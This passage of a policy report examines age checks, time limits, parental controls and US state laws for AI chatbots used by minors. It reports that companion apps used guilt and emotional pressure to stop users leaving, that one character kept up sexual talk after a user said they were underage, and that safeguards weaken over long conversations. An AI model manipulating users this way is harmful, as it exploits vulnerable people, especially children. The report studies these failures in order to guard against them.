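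No comparable figure exists for adults classed as minors, only complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given the teenage version, including some who paid for ChatGPT. Such complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because adults classed correctly have no reason to post about it.

### What the error rates mean for a million accounts

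Suppose that a chatbot has a million accounts and that minors own 10% of them. An invented age-prediction system misses 12% of the minors, the rate reported for ChatGPT, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

- Minors treated as adults: 100,000 × 0.12 = 12,000
- Adults treated as minors: 900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000

The system correctly places 88,000 minors in the teenage version, which has 133,000 users in total. A third of those users are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

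The company can change these numbers by moving the threshold for treating someone as a minor. With the same system, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of the teenage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 59% |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
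| High | 25% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one protects 7,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the adults lose and how easily they can get it back. If the teenage version avoids only graphic violence and romantic role-play, many adults will hardly notice.

An appeal process reduces the number of restricted adults but requires them to give up some privacy. If 80% of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults verify their age, 9,000 remain restricted and 36,000 have handed over a selfie or a document. At the low threshold, 108,000 people would hand one over.

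Correctly flagged minors can appeal too. If 10,000 of them tried a face check that wrongly passed 5%, another 500 would get the adult version. The company would then be more confident that these minors were adults, and if it followed OpenAI's practice, it would stop predicting their age.

### The adult version that OpenAI shelved

The 12% error rate mattered more because OpenAI planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced this "adult mode" in October 2025. A minor mistaken for an adult might then have missed the teenage protections and also gained access to explicit content.

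Keegan describes warnings inside OpenAI about minors getting in and adults becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The company's council of mental health experts learned of the decision in January 2026 and unanimously opposed it, concerned about creating a "sexy suicide coach". Better age checks would have addressed only some of these objections, because the worry about dependence also applied to adults.

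OpenAI delayed its erotic chat feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors opposed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports.

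### A teenage version, a ban or one version for everyone

Once an operator has estimated users' ages, it must decide how to treat minors. OpenAI gives them a separate version. Character.AI instead banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, in which a user and a character can talk about anything. The ban took effect on 25 November 2025. In the weeks before, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit as the date approached.

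An operator could also give everyone the same child-safe settings and not check ages at all. In the invented example with a million accounts, the three policies would affect people as follows:

| Policy | 88,000 minors correctly identified | 12,000 minors missed | 45,000 adults wrongly flagged | 855,000 other adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage version | Use a restricted chatbot | Use the adult version | Are restricted until they verify their age | Not affected |
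| Ban on minors | Lose the chatbot | Use the adult version | Lose the chatbot until they verify their age | Not affected |
| Child-safe settings for everyone | Use a restricted chatbot | Use a restricted chatbot | Are restricted | Are restricted |

A separate version for teenagers makes mistakes about age less harmful, since an adult wrongly identified as a teenager can still use most of the chatbot. Teenagers also keep a tool that most of them use for information or schoolwork. But knowing a user's age does little good if the teenage version is unsafe.

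In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. One of the missed self-harm alerts was on an account linked to a parent, so better age prediction would not have helped in that case.

A ban would protect teenagers from failures like these if it kept them out. But it would also give them a stronger reason to lie about their age, and those who succeed would get a chatbot designed for adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that young people still seem to get into Character.AI, based on anecdotes and the many characters and funny conversations they share on TikTok. This is weak evidence about how well the ban works, because it is hard to judge someone's age from a TikTok post, and the conversation may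 have taken place before the ban. Teenagers who obey the ban may move to other companion apps with fewer safeguards.

If an operator applied child-safe settings to everyone, it would need no age data and would miss no minors. But the settings would restrict 900,000 adults in the example, including novelists who write violent scenes and couples who want frank advice about sex. A 17-year-old would also get a chatbot designed for a 9-year-old, unless the operator designed the settings for older teenagers, which would leave younger children less protected.

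Operators can combine these policies. Some protections barely inconvenience adults, such as recognising a suicidal user or stopping a character from continuing a sexual scene after the user says no. If an operator gives everyone these protections, it needs to know users' ages only for the restrictions that adults would object to, and a 14-year-old it mistakes for an adult is in less danger.

### How teenagers described the restrictions

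*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts by young people about companion chatbots such as Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT.

Some users wanted chatbots to block sexual content and set sensible limits for younger people, but objected to losing everything else. One argued that many teenagers used these apps mainly for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. Another had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Users also asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

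A sudden ban may be hardest on those who depend on a chatbot most. One user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. That was an outage, but a ban cuts off access permanently. Character.AI gave its users a few weeks' warning by gradually lowering their daily limit, though these posts can't show whether the warning made the change easier.

Telling the chatbot one's age did not always help either. One user reported that a character began flirting during a role-play and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. In that case, the operator needed software that acted on the user's stated age rather than a better way to estimate it.

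The posts cannot show how common these experiences are, because people who write on Reddit about losing a chatbot probably cared about it more than most. The researchers also didn't verify anyone's age. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out posts that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written, based on clues such as stated ages and mentions of teachers or exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of its picks were correct, but it missed 26% of those it should have found. Operators that infer age from conversations face a similar problem, although they can also use signals such as the age of the account.

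### Objections about privacy and anonymity

OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy, and many of the people who lose privacy as a result are adults. On Reddit, ChatGPT users quoted by TechRadar objected to having to send a selfie to correct the company's mistake, and one threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account. Others suspected that OpenAI was preparing to demand identification from everyone. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study stopped using a platform that asked to verify their face because they feared hackers or being identified.

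OpenAI replies that Persona handles the images and deletes them within a week. This limits the damage from a leak, but a thief could still take whatever images Persona holds at the time. Accounts of what Persona shares with OpenAI also differ. TechRadar wrote that Persona told OpenAI only whether a user was an adult, while OpenAI's current help page says that OpenAI may also receive a date of birth.

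With age prediction, most people don't have to take a selfie, but OpenAI has to analyse the habits and conversation topics of everyone who has not verified their age. Users can email the company to object. Some can also stop the predictions by verifying their age, but they have to give Persona a selfie or a document to do so, which makes it hard to avoid both methods.

Age checks, like the monitoring of private chats, could make people less willing to confide in a chatbot. One user in the Reddit study tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person, and this helped them understand their gender better.

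California's device signal does not require selfies or documents, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has praised it for replacing riskier identity checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, objects that developers will restrict young people more than the law requires, because they can no longer claim not to know a user's age. It also considers such age checks unconstitutional. More than 400 computer scientists signed an open letter warning that laws of this kind would create surveillance infrastructure without keeping minors away from restricted content.

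An age bracket reveals much less than a passport, but it goes to every app the law covers, including apps that don't need to know how old their users are. A dishonest developer could use it to find out which users are children.

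## Do time limits, reminders and parental controls help?

Once an operator has estimated a user's age, it can limit when and how long that person uses the chatbot, as well as what the chatbot says. It might suggest a break after an hour, or let a parent block the account overnight. Several trials have examined whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. None of the trials described here tested a break reminder or a time cap, so the evidence for those controls is indirect.

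### What companies offer

ChatGPT has suggested breaks to users of all ages during long sessions since August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI measures success by whether people return, so a shorter session need not count against the company's targets. Character.AI reminds every user after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Claude's reminders are off until a user turns them on and chooses a daily amount of time. When a reminder appears, the user can stop chatting, snooze it or dismiss it, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*.

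Quiet hours are set times when a chatbot is unavailable or discourages use. In ChatGPT, a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can set one period when the teenager's account does not work. In Claude, users set quiet hours for themselves and can click "Continue" to ignore them.

| Control | Chatbot | On by default? | Can the user carry on chatting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
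| Break reminder | Character.AI | Yes | Yes |
| Break reminder | Claude | No | Yes |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | ChatGPT for Teens | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet hours | ChatGPT, linked teenage accounts | No | No |
| Quiet hours | Claude | No | Yes |
| Memory switched off | ChatGPT, linked teenage accounts | No | Yes, without saved memories |
| Two-hour daily cap | Character.AI, minors, late 2025 | Yes | No |

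When a parent links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, safety alerts and a content filter are on by default, but quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at set times, are off. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists no daily time limit, so a parent can block ChatGPT after 10 p.m. but cannot limit it to an hour a day. A teenager can get around quiet hours by unlinking the accounts or opening a second account.

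Other companies offer parents different controls. Character.AI reports to parents how much time a child spends in the app, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Meta lets teenagers use its AI characters only if a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an August 2026 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Companies can also stop sending the phone notifications that draw users back to an app. The CHATBOT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let parents turn these notifications off.

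A few chatbots can end a conversation themselves. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in August 2025, for extreme cases such as persistent abuse, and instructed them not to use it when someone may be in danger. The user can open a new chat immediately, so this does little to limit the time people spend chatting.

### Two reasons for a limit

One reason to limit time with a chatbot is that heavy use may itself do harm, for instance by replacing time with friends. Researchers have to follow people for weeks or months to find out whether it does. The other reason is that safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer. Researchers can test this with simulated users, and the evidence for it is stronger.

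But a daily cap does little about safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on. Weilnhammer and colleagues saw replies get worse within ten exchanges. At a minute per exchange, that is within ten minutes, long before an hourly reminder appears. A break also changes little if the user returns to the same conversation, because the earlier messages still influence the replies. An operator could instead limit the length of each conversation and carry any warning signs over to the next one.

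### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores.

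This is weak evidence for time limits, because participants chose for themselves how long to chat. Someone going through a break-up might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest was under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who chats for three hours. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but everyone used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, caused the drop.

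A later trial provides better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid them to give up AI assistants. Software blocked more than 30 assistants, for 14 days in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, but the difference was small. It was about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 participants who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, those from the 14-day group were still less lonely.

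Most of these people used AI mainly for practical tasks. Some said that during the trial they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Giving up AI did not improve mood or general well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

The result also gives little support to a cap aimed at heavy users. The fall in people's loneliness did not detectably depend on how many minutes a day they had spent with AI, although those who had held ChatGPT accounts longest benefited more. A two-hour daily cap would not affect someone who uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day, but in this trial such people seemed to gain as much from stopping as heavier users did.

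Companion chatbots might have different effects, because people use them for company. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no overall effect on people's social lives or loneliness, but the chatbot seemed to have more influence on people who thought of it as human-like. A chatbot's company may still help less than a person's. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which texting a companion chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned student. The students had met briefly beforehand, which may explain some of the difference.

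Three weeks may be too short for harm to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those using chatbots most intensively at follow-up had lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person explained most of the link. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, social life and well-being at the same time, so people who had become isolated for other reasons may have turned to chatbots. An earlier survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found no direct link between session length and loneliness.

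Some chatbots may do people good. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial, students given a well-being app called Flourish reported more positive emotions than those without it. A law that capped time on all chatbots equally would also limit apps like this one.

### A friendly manner and difficult goodbyes

How a chatbot behaves can affect users' attachment to it even when everyone uses it for about the same time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an open model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

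The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in AI companionship in future. They did not improve people's emotional or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, there was one more for every 11. Training a chatbot to be less warm might therefore prevent some dependence that a time limit would not.

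The same trial tested memory by letting only some of the chatbots use earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on attachment and none on emotional or social health. Switching memory off may therefore do little to prevent attachment, at least among adults in the first month. A teenager who has been talking to a chatbot for a year might respond differently.

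Some companion apps discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps by having a GPT model play a user who chatted briefly with each one and then said goodbye. More than a third of the 1,200 replies used emotional pressure or similar tactics to keep the user chatting. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye. In experiments with adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times.

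A break reminder may have little effect if a favourite character then begs the user to stay. An operator could train its chatbot not to press users to stay when they say goodbye. This would require no age check and take nothing useful away from adults.

Ending a long relationship with a companion chatbot may be harder still. Knox and colleagues point out that a companion can last indefinitely, and that some users feel guilty about deleting one. They suggest giving the companion's story a happy ending, like that of some Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s that found a partner and left home.

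### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Notices that a chatbot is a machine can correct only users who mistake it for a person, and most adults don't. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 98% of participants who saw no label still knew they had been talking to AI. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which was less obvious, made it less persuasive.

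Knowing a companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment either. Namvarpour and colleagues found guilt, grief and distress in posts by young people who knew their companion was not human.

In a February 2026 opinion paper drawing on related research, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could even do harm. They note that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder might strengthen that attachment. A reminder might also make an isolated person feel more alone or, in the worst case, encourage a suicidal user to see death as a way of joining the chatbot. The researchers call for studies of when to send reminders and when to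 pause them.

Children may need reminders more than adults do. Child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted chatbots to tell young people explicitly that they were talking to AI. One worried that a child who believed a person was listening would not seek real therapy, while another warned that the wording should not make a child more anxious. Even among adults, a month with a warmer chatbot raised belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100 in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

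A notice at the start of a chat and an honest answer whenever a user asks would meet much of this need. Repeating the notice on a timer adds little information and could interrupt someone in distress.

### China's limits on video games

The closest large test of legal time limits comes from video games. In 2019 China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online play on most days. In 2021 it reduced this to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Games companies had to check players' identities to enforce the limits. China has since adopted a reminder rule for chatbots.

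In a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues looked for a fall in heavy play after the 2019 limits. They analysed records of more than seven billion hours of play in games that used software from the company Unity. They found no fall. Heavy play became 1.14 times as likely in any given week, an increase they had decided in advance would be too small to matter. A further analysis covering the 2021 limits did not change the conclusion.

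The study does not show that the limits failed with children. The records did not identify which players were minors, so a drop in children's play could have been hidden by adults who played as much as before. Children may also have played on adults' accounts. Still, if the limits had greatly reduced heavy play overall, these records should have shown it.

Time limits would probably be harder to apply to chatbots than to games. A teenager who reaches the limit on one chatbot can open another within seconds, and a limit on a general assistant would cut off help with schoolwork along with everything else.

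### Who uses parental controls

OpenAI's descriptions of its parental controls do not include the number of families that use them. Reported use of parental controls on social media is low. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told US senators in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's parental controls, while the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. The *Washington Post* reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

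Pew's survey of teenagers suggested that some parents don't know their child uses a chatbot at all. Parents who do know may want different controls from those that experts recommend. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious message as a high risk, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. Parents wanted notifications about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, with summaries and advice on how to raise the subject. Experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis and otherwise rely on safeguards aimed at the young person. Both groups liked the idea of a chatbot that gently ends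 a risky conversation instead of abruptly refusing.

ChatGPT's controls are closer to what the experts wanted, because parents get alerts about serious dangers but cannot read conversations. Broader monitoring could also damage trust within families. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star out of five.

### Should the law set time limits?

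The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) opposes a legal cap on how long children can use chatbots. It argues that a cap would override parents, who can better judge what is harmful or valuable for their own child. Companies would have to check more users' ages to enforce it, and children could get around it by using a second account or a parent's. ITIF also expects lawsuits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It opposes compulsory break reminders too, because streaming services can choose whether to show them, and it predicts that people will click past warnings as they do with cookie notices. It would rather give parents time limits and other controls that are easy to find and use.

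The trials support part of this argument. None identified a number of minutes beyond which chatbot use becomes harmful, and ITIF is right that research has not shown chatbots to be addictive in the way cigarettes are. But Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependence in a minority of users after only four weeks. ITIF also says most platforms already have time and memory controls, but these help few children if they are off by default and parents rarely turn them on.

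Supporters of legal limits can reply that optional controls mostly protect children whose parents are already attentive. A limit that applies by default, such as California's one-hour and two-hour limits, also protects other children. If parents can change it, they still have the final say. Supporters can also argue that companies have little commercial reason to discourage use, and that governments should not wait years for better trials when a reminder is such a small burden.

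These replies address the objection that limits override parents better than they address doubts about whether limits work. A two-hour cap could interrupt a student revising for an exam without affecting a lonely teenager who spends 40 minutes every night with a companion chatbot that sends messages pleading with them to stay.

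## What do US state laws require companies to build?

In 2025, New York and California each passed a fairly short law that requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol and, in some circumstances, to disclose that they are not human. In 2026, both states passed far more demanding laws about children, which cover a chatbot's memory, its tone and, in California, how long a child can use it. Ten other states have also passed companion chatbot laws.

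### The 2025 laws

New York's first law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026.

Article 47 covers AI companions. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines these as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot apparently has to do all three, so one that never asks about feelings unprompted may fall outside the law. Article 47 also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could claim that exclusion even if many people treat the assistant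 as a friend.

Whether SB 243 covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do. The law's text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong expect this definition to cover some general assistants, because a chatbot can meet it without being designed for companionship.

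Both laws prohibit offering a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. New York requires a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service. California requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The California operator must also publish details of the protocol online.

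A New York operator therefore needs something that detects danger in users' messages, such as an input classifier. A Californian operator also needs a control on the chatbot's replies, such as training or an output classifier. Neither law sets an error rate for these controls. A pop-up triggered by keywords might technically comply with both laws, although New York's attorney general could argue that reasonable efforts now require more. A protocol may also work badly. Companion apps rarely mentioned crisis services in Liao and colleagues' tests, though the researchers may not have used American accounts.

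The laws differ on disclosure too. New York requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If an operator knew that a user was a minor, SB 243 also required it to tell the user that they were talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

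### Adam's Law: check ages or protect everyone

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but replaces that law's duties towards known minors with a much longer list. The text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections designed for children. To determine age, it relies first on the signal from the user's device. If that doesn't work, for instance because the user opens the chatbot in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, draft regulations under that law would allow age estimates from faces, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of age.

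This creates an odd difference between apps and websites. A 15-year-old who once entered their age as 30 on their phone could count as an adult in the app, but might have to pass a face check to get the adult version in a browser.

An operator can avoid determining users' ages by giving everyone the children's protections, but adults would then get the children's time limits too. The operator may lift those limits only for someone it actually knows to be an adult. Few operators are likely to impose a two-hour cap on adults who use a general assistant for work, so most will probably determine ages.

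The law also gives companies a reason to exclude children. An operator that does so must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does this, but it avoids most of the other duties, including the time limits, the parental controls, the independent audits, and the risk assessment that California requires before launching a new or substantially changed chatbot.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for repealing SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of its new duties begin on 1 July. For those six months, California will apparently have neither the old three-hour break reminder nor the new time limits. SB 243 will still require a crisis protocol for users of every age.

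### Settings that only a parent can change

Adam's Law sets four defaults for children:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of the operator's companion chatbots combined.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a 17-year-old whose parents take no interest cannot get more than two hours. Few parents seem to turn controls on, but these settings are strictest by default.

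Companies will have to build some of this from scratch, such as a daily limit for ChatGPT. Operators must also promote the controls to parents and let a parent block the chatbot completely for a child under 16.

The memory rule has two exceptions. An operator may keep whatever it needs to ensure the child's safety, which should allow OpenAI's notes about earlier signs of danger. It may also leave memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if it builds effective guardrails that keep its safety measures from weakening. The law mentions limits on long conversations as one possible guardrail, and these fit the evidence better than a daily cap.

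### What California requires in a crisis

When a child is at risk, the operator must provide a clear and timely referral to a crisis service. If it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

- Alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless the alert would put the child at risk of serious harm. The operator must tell the child about the alert.
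- Give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. A phone number in the middle of a reply would probably not be enough, but a button like the one in Gemini might be.

The operator can choose the crisis line without notifying a parent, unless it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. In that case, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

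The stronger duty begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat is imminent. A company that reviews flagged conversations carefully will make that finding more often than one that hardly looks, so the wording could discourage careful review. But prosecutors could argue that a protocol with no serious attempt to assess danger is negligent.

Adam's Law also lists 14 things that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent their chatbots from doing with children. Some also appear in companies' own rules, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Others concern the child's relationship with the chatbot, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The list also includes discouraging breaks, helping a child get round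 parental controls, and trying to diagnose or treat a health problem unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Emotional reliance will be the hardest of these to test for, because it can develop even when each reply is acceptable on its own.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says that the governor's approval memo may change this date and that one news report gave 1 June.

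This law covers far more systems than Article 47 does. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude appear to fit. Customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects. A company's internal tools are also exempt.

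The law lists twelve unsafe features. California has a similar rule for most of them:

| Feature New York withholds | Closest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | No romantic interest or claims of special understanding |
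| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No rule on opinions; no appeals for purchases to keep the relationship |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | None |
| Using health or personal matters learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | Memory off by default, with an exception for safety |
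| Deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine | Repeated notices that the chatbot is AI |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general names them in regulations | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouragement of similar behaviour |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No discouraging a child from telling an adult or professional |
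| Putting engagement above safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

An operator may offer these features only to users it has checked by an approved method and does not know to be minors. Until the attorney general's rules are in place, the operator must offer at least two methods, one of which must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator can accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. A device signal based on a self-declared age might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

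The company must withhold the features from everyone whose age it has not checked, including adults. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an adult who wants a chatbot's opinion on a film may first have to prove their age.

Some of the clauses are very broad. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final version dropped that condition and doesn't define flattery, so a chatbot that says "That's a smart question" might break the law. The ban on opinions applies even when the user asks for one. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

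New York's memory clause may cause the most trouble because, unlike California's, it has no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety notes could let ChatGPT connect the 16-year-old's question about painkillers with her message of a week earlier. Read literally, New York's law would forbid this, because the notes would carry information about her mental health from an earlier session. The ban on unprompted emotional questions could also discourage companies from letting the chatbot ask how she is. The attorney general could issue rules that allow both, and these clauses would be a good place to start.

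### Reasonable measures, or no failures at all

California requires reasonable measures to prevent bad replies, while New York's law makes it unlawful to provide the unsafe features. This difference matters because training cannot guarantee that a chatbot will never flatter a teenager.

A company sued in New York could argue that a single stray compliment is not a "design feature". But the law defines design features by the outputs they generate "at any point" in a conversation, which weakens that argument. If the courts accept it anyway, the law will work much like California's; otherwise, every general assistant available to minors in New York will probably break the law.

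Connecticut uses a third kind of test. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), companies may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including, with narrow exceptions, offering mental health services.

A model can be capable of something it almost never does, and published safety tests such as SAFE-Teen could make a failure foreseeable. On a strict reading, Connecticut's test could therefore keep nearly every general assistant away from minors. A court might instead ask whether harm is foreseeable in ordinary use with all the company's safeguards running.

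### How the other states compare

Tobey and colleagues published their comparison on 1 September 2026, before Adam's Law and New York's second law. It covers New York, California and Hawaii, whose laws were already in force, and nine states whose laws take effect in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Other counts are higher, probably because they include other kinds of chatbot law.

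| Type of duty | Which of the 12 states | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All | Washington also requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user; several states require this only for minors |
| Detect suicidal statements and refer users to help | All | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for severe or repeated signs |
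| Give minors extra protection, such as limits on sexual content and manipulation | All except New York and Rhode Island | Connecticut uses its "capable of" test |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and Georgia | Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals | Several | Most concern mental health care; Colorado adds other professions, including dietitians and lawyers |

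New York and California have since added age checks, and New York has also added protections for minors. States also define chatbots differently. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the other states' definitions require something more like a relationship with the user. At least eight states, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah, have separate laws on chatbots that offer or claim to offer mental health care.

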